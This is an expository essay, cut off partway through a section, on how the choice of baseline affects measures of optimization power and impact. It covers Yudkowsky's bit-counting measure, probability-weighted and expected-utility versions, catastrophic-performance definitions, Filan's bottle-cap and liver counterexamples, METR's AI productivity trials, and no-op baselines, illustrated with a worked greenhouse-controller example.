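# Choosing the Baseline for Measuring How Much a System Shapes Outcomes

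## What it means to measure how much a system shapes an outcome

Measuring how much a system shapes an outcome means putting a number on the difference the system makes to what happens. The system can be a person, a thermostat, a company or an AI, and the outcome can be a warm room or a won chess game. An AI that steers the world strongly toward the wrong states is dangerous, so some AI safety researchers try to measure the strength of this steering, which they call optimization. Others try to train an AI to leave its surroundings mostly undisturbed, and they have to compute the size of a disturbance before they can penalize it. Both groups need a baseline, the case they compare against to measure the system's effect.

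A gardener leaves an automatic heater to protect a greenhouse overnight and finds the plants unharmed in the morning. The heater deserves almost no credit if the night was mild, because the plants would have survived anyway, but nearly all the credit if there was a hard frost. The gardener sees the same result in both cases, so measuring the heater's effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which nobody observes.

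Psychologists who study causal judgment build the same comparison into their models. *Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition* describes a model of how people judge whether ball A caused ball B to go through a gate, which compares what happened with what would have happened if ball A had not been there. Gerstenberg et al., in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, start by assuming that only things that made a difference are causes. Removing ball A is only one possible baseline, though. If ball A instead lay still on the table, perhaps in ball B's way, the judgment might change.

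### Outcomes, preferences and defaults

An outcome is one way things can turn out, and a full list of outcomes covers every possibility without overlap. A preference ordering ranks the outcomes from worse to better but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the differences between the numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another.

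The ranking alone is enough when outcomes are certain, but not when someone has to choose between gambles, as a comment under one of the posts discussed below illustrates. Suppose five outcomes are ranked A, B, C, D, E from worst to best. One option gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If A, B, C and D have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first option has an expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by probability) of 2.4. The second option has an expected utility of 2.1 if E has a utility of 3.5, and 3 if E has a utility of 5. Which option is better therefore depends on the utility of E, even though the ranking is the same in both cases.

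The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives utilities from consistent choices between gambles, but it does not fix their scale or zero point. If we multiply every utility by 10, or add 1,000 to each, the function still describes the same preferences, so we cannot conclude anything from a utility of 7 alone.

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. When an agent follows a policy in an environment, each outcome has some probability. The default distribution, written p, gives the probabilities of the same outcomes in the baseline case. Measuring the system's influence means comparing these two sets of probabilities using an ordering or a utility function.

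### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The best-known measure of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gave the recipe. Take the outcome that the process achieved and collect every possible outcome that ranks equal or higher in the process's preference ordering. Divide the number of those by the number of all possible outcomes. Then take minus the logarithm to base 2, which turns the fraction into bits:

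OP(x) = −log₂ ( number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes )

OP stands for optimization power. It depends on the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieves. If a system achieves the second best of eight outcomes, that fraction is 2/8, or 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. The best of eight would score 3 bits and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst one. Each additional bit halves the fraction, so at 20 bits only about one in a million outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved.

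Yudkowsky uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a car. Even if the car still runs, most ways of reassembling the air conditioner's parts would leave it without working air conditioning. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the Corolla is far from the best possible vehicle, but its designers still had to find a design within a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements.

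The score does not account for effort, so two processes that reach the same outcome get the same number of bits, even if one of them took a billion years. To measure intelligence, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and by that measure he called evolution stupid by human standards. A system with enough resources may therefore have high optimization power without being intelligent.

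The score also depends on whose preferences one uses. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a second post from 2008, Yudkowsky imagines flipping a coin 30 times. Any particular string of heads and tails has a one in 2³⁰ chance, so a mind that wanted exactly that string would score 30 bits if it came up. Those 30 bits mean nothing without an independent reason to think the mind has that preference. He therefore attributes a preference to a system only when doing so makes its future behavior easier to predict.

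Yudkowsky also hoped the number would serve as evidence of an optimizer, since a result that is very improbable without one should be a strong sign that one is present. A commenter under the post objected that the strength of the evidence also depends on how probable the result is with an optimizer. If any optimizer one might plausibly meet would reach at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right. The bits measure how far up the ordering a result lies relative to some comparison, and whether anything aimed at that result is a separate inference.

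Yudkowsky's two posts describe the baseline differently. In *Optimization* it is a random selection from the space of outcomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power* it is a "prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities", meaning what one would expect with no optimizer around. The two baselines match only if every outcome would be equally likely without an optimizer, which is almost never true outside games of chance. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), an early response to the definition, makes a related complaint, asking what exactly "a million random tries" means.

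### Replacing the count with a default probability

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, settle the ambiguity in favor of probabilities. They keep the ordering and the logarithm but replace the fraction of outcomes with the default probability of doing at least as well:

OP(x) = −log₂ ( sum of p(x′) over all outcomes x′ at least as good as x )

Two bits now mean that an outcome at least this good would have happened by default one time in four. If p is uniform, the score is the same as the one from counting outcomes, so counting amounts to choosing a uniform default distribution. Other choices of p can change the score. In the earlier example, a system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes scores 1 bit if the two best outcomes have a total default probability of 1/2, and 6 bits if that total is 1/64.

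Systems rarely guarantee a single outcome, so the two authors also score an action by its average. They take the bits for each outcome, weight them by the probability that the outcome occurs when the system takes the action, and add up:

OP(a) = sum over all outcomes x of pₐ(x) × OP(x)

Here pₐ is the distribution that action a produces. A policy works in the same way, with the probabilities that the policy produces.

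Using probabilities lets the measure account for circumstances. A critic in the thread under the post gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A bare count over all possible states gives equal credit in both places, because the taco ranks equally high in each. A default distribution that makes tacos rarer in the desert gives more bits to someone who gets one there. The critic also objected that working out the default distribution is "the entire problem". This seems right, because all the information about what was easy and what was hard is now in p.

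MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel don't settle on one meaning for p. In their first post, it stands for beliefs about the outcome "if we don't act, or if we take some default action", and a footnote adds a third reading, beliefs held before anyone acts. In their follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), p describes either the state of affairs before the optimizing or a counterfactual world without it. These readings can differ greatly. For example, a greenhouse at dusk is still warm from the day, but if nobody does anything overnight, it may be full of frozen seedlings by dawn.

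### The difference in expected utility

Anyone who has a utility function, and so more than a ranking, can use a simpler measure. Compute the expected utility with the system, compute the expected utility under the baseline, and subtract:

expected-utility difference = (expected utility with the system) − (expected utility under p)

Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, came close to this early on. He was dissatisfied with a measure that looks only at how much probability lies above the achieved outcome. That share can be the same in two situations even if the outcomes above are far better in one of them. A system that stops at the same level in both then misses much more in one, but gets the same score in bits. So he compared the whole distribution of utility without the optimizer to the distribution after it acts, and required any measure to rise and fall with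 expected utility. He then looked for a formula under which steady optimization would make utility grow exponentially, and ended up dividing by the absolute value of expected utility, which he himself found ad hoc. A commenter suggested simply using the change in expected utility, which looks like good advice.

*Optimisation Measures* gives an example where the two measures disagree badly. Three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, each with a default probability of 1/3. One system always achieves the middle outcome, and another achieves the best outcome half the time and the worst the other half.

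| | Expected utility | Expected-utility difference | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.33 | 0 | |
| Always the middle outcome | 3 | +0.67 | 0.58 |
| Half best, half worst | 2 | −0.33 | 0.79 |

The gambling system leaves things worse on average than the default would have, yet it scores more bits than the reliable one because the measure adds bits for rare good outcomes and subtracts none for bad ones.

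The units of the difference are arbitrary, so multiplying all utilities by 10 makes every difference ten times larger. Dividing by a fixed gap, such as the distance between the best and worst outcomes, solves this problem. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found the result correct but dull because it is just expected utility with the zero moved, though they also proved that only rescaled versions of it meet a short list of natural requirements.

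### Why the comparison cannot be skipped

Yudkowsky's count seems to need only a list of outcomes and a ranking, not a baseline, but its result depends on which outcomes are listed. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example. Suppose the list ranks "the laws of physics continue unbroken" first, followed by any number of outcomes in which the laws are broken in different ways. Any system that leaves physics intact, such as a stone, has then achieved the best of an enormous number of outcomes.

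Achieving the second best of eight outcomes gives a score of 2 bits. If we add impossible catastrophes to the bottom of the ranking until it has 2²³ entries, a little over eight million, two outcomes are still at least as good as the one achieved, but the fraction is now 2 in 2²³ and the score is 22 bits. The score rises even though the system has done nothing new, and adding more impossible outcomes would raise it without limit. The probability version avoids this problem because impossible outcomes have default probability 0 and add nothing to the sum, so the score doesn't change.

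Counting only realistic outcomes still assumes a crude default distribution, because it gives the excluded outcomes a probability of zero and all the others the same probability. The score also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Someone who records "the plants froze" as one outcome will get a different score for the same night than someone who records it as a thousand outcomes, one for each pattern of damage. The commenter concluded more generally that a measure presented as needing no counterfactual prior will turn out to be equivalent to some choice of one.

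Expected utility also needs a comparison with a baseline, but for a different reason. Adding a constant to a utility function does not change the preferences it represents, so an expected utility of 0.9 or 900 does not measure influence until we subtract the baseline's expected utility. Altair looked for a natural zero and proposed the point at which an optimizer has no resources and so cannot act. He conceded that if this were right, there would be more to utility than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms contain. Even if we accept his zero, knowing when the optimizer is helpless does not tell us whether the plants would have lived without it.

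### A greenhouse controller

An example with made-up numbers illustrates the effect of the baseline. A controller heats a greenhouse overnight. Its policy is a rule that sets how much to heat at each thermometer reading. The outcome is good if the temperature stays in range all night and bad otherwise. The good outcome has utility 1 and the bad outcome utility 0. The controller achieves the good outcome with probability 7/8.

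With only two outcomes, a single number determines the default distribution. If the good outcome has default probability p, the bad outcome has default probability 1 − p.

Take the bits first. When the controller succeeds, the only outcome at least as good is success itself, which has default probability p, so success scores −log₂ p. When it fails, both outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. Their default probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so failure scores 0 bits whatever p is. Weighting by the controller's own probabilities gives

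expected bits = 7/8 × (−log₂ p) + 1/8 × 0 = 7/8 × (−log₂ p)

For the other measure, the expected utility with the controller is 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 7/8, and under the baseline it is p. So

expected-utility difference = 7/8 − p

Each time p halves, the expected bits rise by 7/8, so they grow without limit as p approaches 0, and the formula has no finite value at p = 0. The expected-utility difference never exceeds 7/8. When p is 7/8, the controller does no better than the baseline and the difference is 0, but the expected bits are still about 0.17. When p is above 7/8, the difference is negative while the bits remain positive.

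The leftover 0.17 comes from the rule that failure scores 0. The expected bits are zero only when p is 1 or when the system is certain to produce an outcome as bad as any the default could produce, which here means failure. In a greenhouse where the default would keep the temperature in range every other night, a faulty controller that does so only one night in eight makes things much worse, with an expected-utility difference of −3/8, but it still scores 1/8 of a bit. A small positive number of bits therefore doesn't show that a system helped, and judging harm requires the expected-utility difference.

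MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried a hybrid that stays in bits but takes the size of the utility gaps into account. They measured every utility from the worst outcome upward and asked what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the greenhouse all of it comes from success, so the share is 1 and success scores 0 bits for every p, which is useless. Suppose we add an outcome in which the greenhouse turns into a volcano, with utility −1,000 and default probability 0. The score for success then rises to almost exactly −log₂ p. They rejected the hybrid because impossible outcomes can change the score like this, although the danger they describe is that the score sinks arbitrarily low, and in the greenhouse it rises.

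We still need to find p, which the description of the greenhouse does not include. Altair had the same difficulty describing the world "in the absence of" an optimizer. He asked whether the matter that composes it is gone, or present but "not acting", and in the second case what counts as a null action. Four answers are in common use, and each gives the greenhouse its own value of p while leaving the 7/8 unchanged. The removal baseline is what would have happened if the controller had not been there. The no-op baseline is what would have happened if the controller had been installed but did nothing. The random baseline draws actions, policies or outcomes by chance. The typical-agent baseline replaces the controller with an ordinary one, which is close to Yudkowsky's remark that people judge a solution by presuming a base level of intelligence.

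## Comparing with a world that lacks the system

To work out the removal baseline, we start from the situation just before the system entered, leave the system out, and let everything else carry on, including any people who would have stepped in to do the job. The default distribution p describes that world. As the researcher Abram Demski has pointed out, leaving a system out requires knowing which parts of the world belong to it, but this is easy enough when the system is a robot or a box on the wall.

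### A robot and a greenhouse

In an example from the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone builds a robot to tidy a room, which can end up either tidy or untidy. The builder puts the probability that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1/2048. The robot then tidies the room. No outcome ranks above a tidy room, so the score is −log₂(1/2048), or 11 bits. If the builder has a housemate who would have tidied up half the time, the robot scores 1 bit for the same work.

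The example was a response to one participant's objection that a measure based on prior beliefs seems to make a system less of an optimizer the more one knows about it. Whoever wrote the tidying program already knows the result, so it can't surprise them. But the score stays at 11 bits even if the builder is certain the robot will succeed, because the 1/2048 probability describes the room without the robot. Learning more about that room can move the score either way. If the probability turns out to be 1/4096, the score rises to 12 bits, and if the builder finds out about the housemate, it drops to 1 bit.

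Another participant worried that the room without the robot is only imagined. The reply was that one can run an experiment instead, by making a mess and recording what happens with the robot, then making the same mess again and recording what happens without it.

The greenhouse works the same way. With no controller installed, half the nights are mild enough for the temperature to stay in range, so p = 1/2. The controller succeeds with probability 7/8, which gives

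expected bits = 7/8 × (−log₂ 1/2) = 0.875

expected-utility difference = 7/8 − 1/2 = 3/8

Over 80 nights, the plants would have been fine on 40 without the controller, and they are fine on 70 with it, a net gain of 30 nights. We can't tell from that figure which nights the controller changed. It may have protected the plants on 30 of the 40 cold nights and done no harm on the mild ones, or protected them on all 40 cold nights and overheated them on 10 mild ones.

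The score in bits also depends on what the gardener knows about the weather. If the gardener knows that tonight will be mild, p should be 1, and the controller's success scores 0 bits. If the gardener knows that tonight will be too cold, p is 0, and the formula gives no finite score. Averaged over both kinds of night, the expected-utility difference is still 3/8, but the bits have no finite average. Anyone reporting a score in bits therefore has to state how much the person who set p knew about the circumstances.

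### How far below the world without the agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, build the removal baseline into a formal model. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that chooses an action at each step based on an environment that is in some state. For each action a, a table Pₐ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A reward function scores each state by the preferences of the designer, the person who decides whether to deploy the agent.

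To this they add one more table, P∅, which gives the chances of moving between states when nobody has deployed the agent. It belongs to none of the agent's actions. Starting from the state of the world when the agent becomes available, we let events unfold according to P∅ and add up the rewards:

V∅ = expected value of r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the successive states, r is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Marklund and colleagues call V∅ the baseline value. The expectation also averages over what the designer doesn't know, including the exact form of the designer's own preferences, since nobody has written them all down.

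An agent is detrimental if its expected total falls below V∅, because the designer would have done better not to deploy it. P∅ covers everything else that happens, including what people do. In the paper's examples, people keep improving the world if left alone, so an agent can fall below V∅ just by stopping their progress.

A robot that breaks a vase and does nothing useful also ends up below V∅, but a broken vase isn't a catastrophe. One reference point can only separate better from worse. The size of the shortfall doesn't help by itself, because its units are arbitrary, so defining a catastrophe requires a second point to set the scale.

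They considered using the worst possible outcome as the baseline, the one that a knowledgeable and malicious agent would bring about. They rejected it because people usually fear that AI will pursue a goal other than harm and do damage along the way. People who clear a rainforest are disastrous for its animals, but much less so than people who set out to torture them.

An alternative to using the world without the agent as the baseline is the orthogonal value, V⊥, which is the expected total reward of a course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences. Formally, the sequence of states is statistically independent of the reward function, and its distribution is the one that the shortest computer program can describe. The state might be chosen uniformly at random at every step, or stay blank forever. The real world without the agent is very different, because people have already shaped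 it to their liking and will continue to do so. Some of the match between the world and people's preferences also arose without human effort, since people evolved to want the oxygen that was already there.

With both points in place, an expected total V is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅

When V∅ is larger than V⊥, this means that the agent has lost at least a fraction η of the gap between them:

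fraction lost = (V∅ − V) ÷ (V∅ − V⊥)

The paper computes both values for a toy world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares. Reward is highest around one square and lowest around another, and each is equally likely to be anywhere. A path chosen without regard to them earns 0 on average, so V⊥ = 0. The starting position tends to be near the good square, which represents past human work, and it drifts closer even without the agent. As a result, V∅ ≈ 7.8, with about 4.1 from the good start and 3.7 from further progress.

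An agent that scores 7.7 in this world has lost 0.1 of the 7.8-point gap, or a little over 1%, which is about the right size of loss for the vase. An agent that freezes everything in its starting position scores 4.1 and has lost about 47%, even though it has destroyed nothing. An agent that scores 0 has lost the whole gap.

It is hard to say whether losing 47% of a grid score is a catastrophe, since nobody would recognize any path through the grid as one. The computer game Minecraft gives a clearer example. Suppose a player spends a long time building a city before an AI joins in to help. If the world were a random arrangement of blocks, or only air, the city would be gone, and people do call that kind of loss a catastrophe. Either world would still be far better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia of spiders might be a city of spider-shaped buildings.

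This argument is informal and depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. One could invent a language in which the perfect city has the shortest description, although the paper dismisses such languages as pathological. The scale also becomes meaningless if V∅ is no higher than V⊥, which could happen if people left to themselves were making things worse. The paper also takes P∅ as given, so finding p remains difficult.

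### The bottle cap and the liver

Marklund and colleagues judge results by comparing them with a world without the system, but they don't infer from a good result that anything was aiming at it. Some definitions of optimization do make that inference, and the AI researcher Daniel Filan argued against them in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). He rejected the idea that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. He counted Yudkowsky's measure among these definitions.

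His first counterexample, which he credits to Demski, is a cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would evaporate, or spill when someone knocked the bottle over. Suppose an open bottle keeps its water through a day in a backpack one time in 1,024, and a capped one always does. The cap then scores 10 bits, nearly as many as the tidying robot. But the cap is just a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimizing.

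Filan himself didn't find this example very compelling. Yudkowsky requires a preference to help predict behavior, which already excludes the cap because it is simpler to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan was uneasy about this defense, because a system that falls short of the optimum in complicated ways should still count as an optimizer even if someone can predict it from its source code. So he looked for a counterexample too complicated to describe so simply.

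His example is his own liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. It is also hard to think of anything the liver could do to make the balance much higher, given how the rest of his body works. By the removal test, the liver is therefore an excellent optimizer of his bank balance. This is absurd, because the liver breaks down waste products, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

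The liver is a counterexample to the plain removal test, which would also make it an optimizer of everything else its owner does while alive, from the books he reads to the taxes he pays. It is less clearly a counterexample to Yudkowsky's extra condition. Someone who believed that the liver was trying to raise a bank balance would predict very little of what it does, so the condition gives no reason to attribute that preference to it. One commenter similarly argued that the liver affects the bank balance only through its owner's health, so health is the better description of what it optimizes.

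Removal can still measure how much an outcome depends on something. Filan's bank balance does depend on his liver, and the water does depend on the cap. But this dependence doesn't show that the liver or the cap is aiming at the result.

### Varying the environment and looking inside

Several commenters tried to repair the definition. One suggested calling the cap and the liver "downstream from an optimizer", since designers made caps and evolution made livers. Filan answered that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, because without the crust there would be no hotels.

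A more promising reply was to change the surroundings as well. A commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that had manufacturing arms and was determined to stay on its bottle. Nobody could get it off, whereas an ordinary cap comes off when someone twists it. On this view, an optimizer achieves its result across a much wider range of circumstances, including some in which others work against it.

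This handles the cap, but the test needs careful wording to handle the liver. The useful test is whether the system keeps reaching the result when circumstances change, which is a different comparison from removing the system. Removing the liver lowers the bank balance in nearly every environment where its owner has an income, because a dead person can't earn, so the liver would wrongly pass a test based on removal. If we instead leave the liver in place and change the environment so that the owner loses his job, the balance falls even though the liver is still there, and the liver correctly fails.

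It also requires a list of circumstances to vary. An ordinary cap does very well if the list contains only bumps and hot days, but badly if it contains people with thirsty children. Choosing what to put on the list is much like choosing a baseline.

Filan preferred to look at how a system produces its behavior. He recognizes gradient ascent as optimization because he can see that it repeatedly takes small steps that each improve some objective. Inspecting a system this way could identify an optimizer without running it, which matters if running it might be dangerous. One commenter proposed three requirements: the system senses the state of something, has at least two ways of behaving that affect it, and connects what it senses to what it does so that some objective tends to rise. The cap fails because it senses nothing and can behave in only one way. The liver senses the blood but not the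 bank account, so it does not count as optimizing the account. Bubbles in boiling water are a borderline case, since it is unclear whether they can move anywhere but up.

The greenhouse controller passes this test because it reads a thermometer and can heat more or less in response. But it would also pass in a climate where it makes no difference. We can learn whether a system is aiming at a result by looking inside it, though we still need a baseline to measure how much it achieved. Filan still endorsed his post in a later review, but wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed the precise definition he was asking for.

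### When something else would have stepped in

Removal can also miss a system that is plainly optimizing. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a type of thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. She seems responsible even though she couldn't have done otherwise. In Filan's version, he plays Go, thinking hard about how to win, while the master Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes, so his side would be more likely to win without him.

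If Filan wins 3/4 of such games and Shin would win 15/16, the expected-utility difference is −3/16. By this measure, Filan hurts his own side, even though he is trying to win and is good at it. The expected bits are still slightly positive, at about 0.07.

A reply under the post disputes the example, arguing that if Filan's real goal were for his side to win, he would be failing to optimize for it by not handing over to Shin, and if his goal were to win by himself, he would be pursuing it well. This is a fair point about a player who knows that Shin is there, but Filan doesn't know, and the commenter admits that it is hard to account for an agent who is mistaken about the situation.

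The problem arises even when the replacement is only as good as the original. Suppose two guards watch a gate, and either of them alone would stop every thief. With no guards, nothing would go missing on one night in eight. If we remove the first guard, the second still stops everyone, so the probability that nothing goes missing is p = 1, and the first guard scores 0 bits and an expected-utility difference of 0. The second guard scores the same. If we remove both, p = 1/8, so together they score 3 bits and a difference of 7/8.

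One repair is to add the guards one at a time. The first guard added contributes 7/8 and the second contributes nothing, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each guard 7/16. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to divide credit or pay, but a manager who wants to know what would change if one guard stayed home tonight should use the removal baseline, which still gives zero.

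By the same arithmetic, a harmful AI might not count as detrimental under the definition of Marklund and colleagues. Suppose that, if one company held its system back, a competitor would deploy another that did exactly the same damage. The competitor's system is then part of the world that P∅ describes, so V∅ is already low and the first company's system isn't detrimental. That may be the right answer for a company deciding whether its own restraint would help, but it is a poor description of what the system did.

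### Taking AI away from programmers

The tidying robot's defender proposed settling the comparison by experiment. That is easy with a room, because anyone can make the same mess twice, but a programmer who has fixed a bug can't fix it again without knowing what worked the first time. Researchers get around this by randomly choosing which tasks programmers may do with the tool and which they must do without it.

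Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from large software projects on which they had worked for five years on average. For each task they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it, and then a simulated coin flip allowed or forbade AI. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The measure was

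S = (average time with AI allowed) ÷ (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks assigned to the AI group happened to be somewhat harder, and the researchers used the forecasts to correct for that. The programmers had defined the tasks before the coin flip, so having AI couldn't improve the result by changing what counted as a task.

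The programmers badly misjudged how long their work would take without AI. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. If we had used their beliefs as the default distribution, we would have measured a substantial benefit, whereas the experiment found that AI slowed them down. Economists and machine learning experts made larger errors, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%.

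The experiment compared allowing AI with forbidding it, which is a smaller difference than always using AI versus never using it. In the screen recordings that the researchers labeled, programmers did not use AI in about one in six of the tasks that allowed it. When AI was forbidden, they could still use search engines, some of which run on AI. The result is limited to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their large, mature projects very well. The researchers warned against extending it to newer models or to small new projects.

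METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks, but this time the comparison became unreliable. METR (2026) reported that more programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. Some didn't finish the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

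The raw results were an 18% reduction in time for the returning programmers (range of uncertainty −38% to +9%) and a 4% reduction for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both ranges include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, since the missing people and tasks are likely to be the ones for which AI helps most. It is considering alternatives, including shorter experiments with higher pay and experiments that allow or forbid AI for each programmer's entire workload. The latter would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but even more people would decline to join.

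The more people rely on a tool, the harder it becomes to observe them without it. Taking the tool away from someone who has organized their work around it also doesn't recreate a world where the tool never existed, because in that world they would have kept their old habits. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal for low-impact AI instead compares against a world where nobody ever switched the AI on.

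When researchers can't make anyone give up a tool, they can compare people with their own past. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in the product. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase by a factor of 2.09.

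But the earlier period differs from April 2026 in much more than AI use. For example, the company had announced a target, and developers might have worked differently because of it. So He and colleagues also compared each developer's change with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If every developer had started splitting work into smaller pieces and this raised the count by 10%, the comparison would subtract that 10%. Their main estimate of the gain is a factor of 1.46.

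This works only if the people who took up AI would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others. The researchers can't be sure of that because developers chose when to start and how much to use it, though output was flat in the months before people started. The estimate also depends on which colleagues are used for comparison. The simplest model gives an average gain of about 42% over the whole time since each developer started. Two methods that compare only with developers who hadn't started yet give about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

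Their 1.46 doesn't contradict the 19% slowdown, because the two studies used different tools, settings and measures. The trial timed tasks that programmers had defined in advance, while the company counted pull requests, which are a poor measure of the code's value. Their check for padding found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

The colleagues who didn't use AI still worked at a company that did. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code, and the number each reviewer had to check had roughly doubled. If that left the non-users less time to write their own code, their output would have been lower than in a company without AI, and the comparison would make AI look more productive than it was.

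## Comparing with a system that does nothing

Another way to measure a system's effect is to leave it in place and ask what would have happened if it had done nothing. To work out this no-op baseline, we start with the world exactly as it was at a chosen moment. From then on, we replace each of the system's actions with the no-op, the action that counts as doing nothing, and let everything else carry on. We get p from what happens next.

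People may react to a system's presence even when it does nothing. A guard asleep in a lit booth still deters some thieves, which an empty gate would not. This baseline also includes whatever the system did before the chosen moment, and in the greenhouse that changes the score a great deal.

At dusk the controller sets the heater to full power, and then it adjusts the power through the night. If it sends no new command after dusk, the heater stays at full power until morning. Only one night in 16 is cold enough for that much heat to keep the temperature in range, and on all the others the greenhouse overheats. So p = 1/16, and

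expected bits = 7/8 × (−log₂ 1/16) = 7/8 × 4 = 3.5

expected-utility difference = 7/8 − 1/16 = 13/16

Against the removal baseline, the same controller had a score of 0.875 bits and a difference of 3/8. Over 80 nights, the plants would be fine on 5 with an idle controller, 40 with no controller, and 70 with a working one. The working controller therefore gains 65 nights over the no-op baseline and 30 over removal.

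The other 35 nights come from the controller's own command at dusk. Running the heater at full power all night damages the plants on the 40 mild nights and saves them only on the 5 coldest. By adjusting the heater later, the controller mostly prevents damage that its dusk command would have caused, and this counts as a benefit under the no-op baseline. If we start the comparison before dusk instead, the idle controller never turns the heater on, and p goes back to 1/2. The 13/16 figure is right for a gardener who wants to know how bad it would be if the controller crashed at nine in the evening, but it is far too high for one deciding whether to buy the controller.

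### The sleeping driver

AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna ran into the same problem of timing when they discussed how to measure one person's effect on another. Their discussion grew out of proposals to penalize an AI's side effects, which often use inaction as the reference state. Krakovna gave the example of a crowded bus on which one passenger steps on your foot and another steals your wallet. Comparing your state before and after the ride combines the effects of both passengers. To isolate the first passenger's effect, she would compare the actual ride with one on which that passenger did nothing and the other still stole your wallet. The difference is a sore foot, which seems right.

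Shah replied with an example about driving. If all the other drivers suddenly did nothing, as if they had fallen into a coma, there would be accidents everywhere and you would be stuck in a huge traffic jam. Compared with that, other drivers have an enormous effect on you just by staying awake, which is not how we usually think about traffic. Krakovna suggested comparing with drivers who never left their garages. Shah objected that the roads would then always be empty, so you would have to count being unable to drive at 120 miles an hour as an effect of other people.

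Suppose a careful driver is in front of you on a narrow road, and you get home on time with probability 0.9. If that driver fell asleep at the wheel, the probability would be 0.2. If the driver had stayed in the garage, it would be 0.95, because the road ahead would be clear. The careful driver has therefore raised your chances by 0.7 or lowered them by 0.05, depending on whether doing nothing means falling asleep at the wheel or staying in the garage.

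Shah himself suggested comparing with what the affected person expected. You expected the driver to drive normally, so normal driving has an effect of about zero, and falling asleep would have a large one. He offered this as an account of what people feel as an impact, without claiming that it would work in a penalty. Krakovna pointed out that this baseline requires a lot of information from people, who may not have one consistent expectation. For example, someone surprised by a friend's behavior often also thinks they should have seen it coming.

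The sleeping driver and the one in the garage both do nothing, but they start at different times. A program trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers usually divide this training into episodes, so the first step of an episode is an obvious time to start. A person's life has no such step, so we could start from this morning in the garage, the day the driver bought the car, or the driver's first lesson. If we go back ten years, someone else may have the driver's job and be on the same road at the same hour, in which case the measured effect on you is close to zero.

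We also can't take inaction literally over such a long period, since a person who did nothing at all would die within a week or two. When we imagine a driver doing nothing for ten years, we are really inventing an ordinary life for them without the car. Shah accepted the start of an episode as a good enough answer for present reinforcement learning, but he expected researchers to stop relying on episodes eventually and then face the same difficulty with AI systems.

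### Which action counts as doing nothing

Once the start is fixed, we still have to decide which action is the no-op. Suppose one company builds the greenhouse controller to send changes, such as "two notches up", and another builds it to send power levels, such as "60%". The heater runs at the same power under both controllers at every minute of the night, but a command of zero means "no change" in the first design and "off" in the second.

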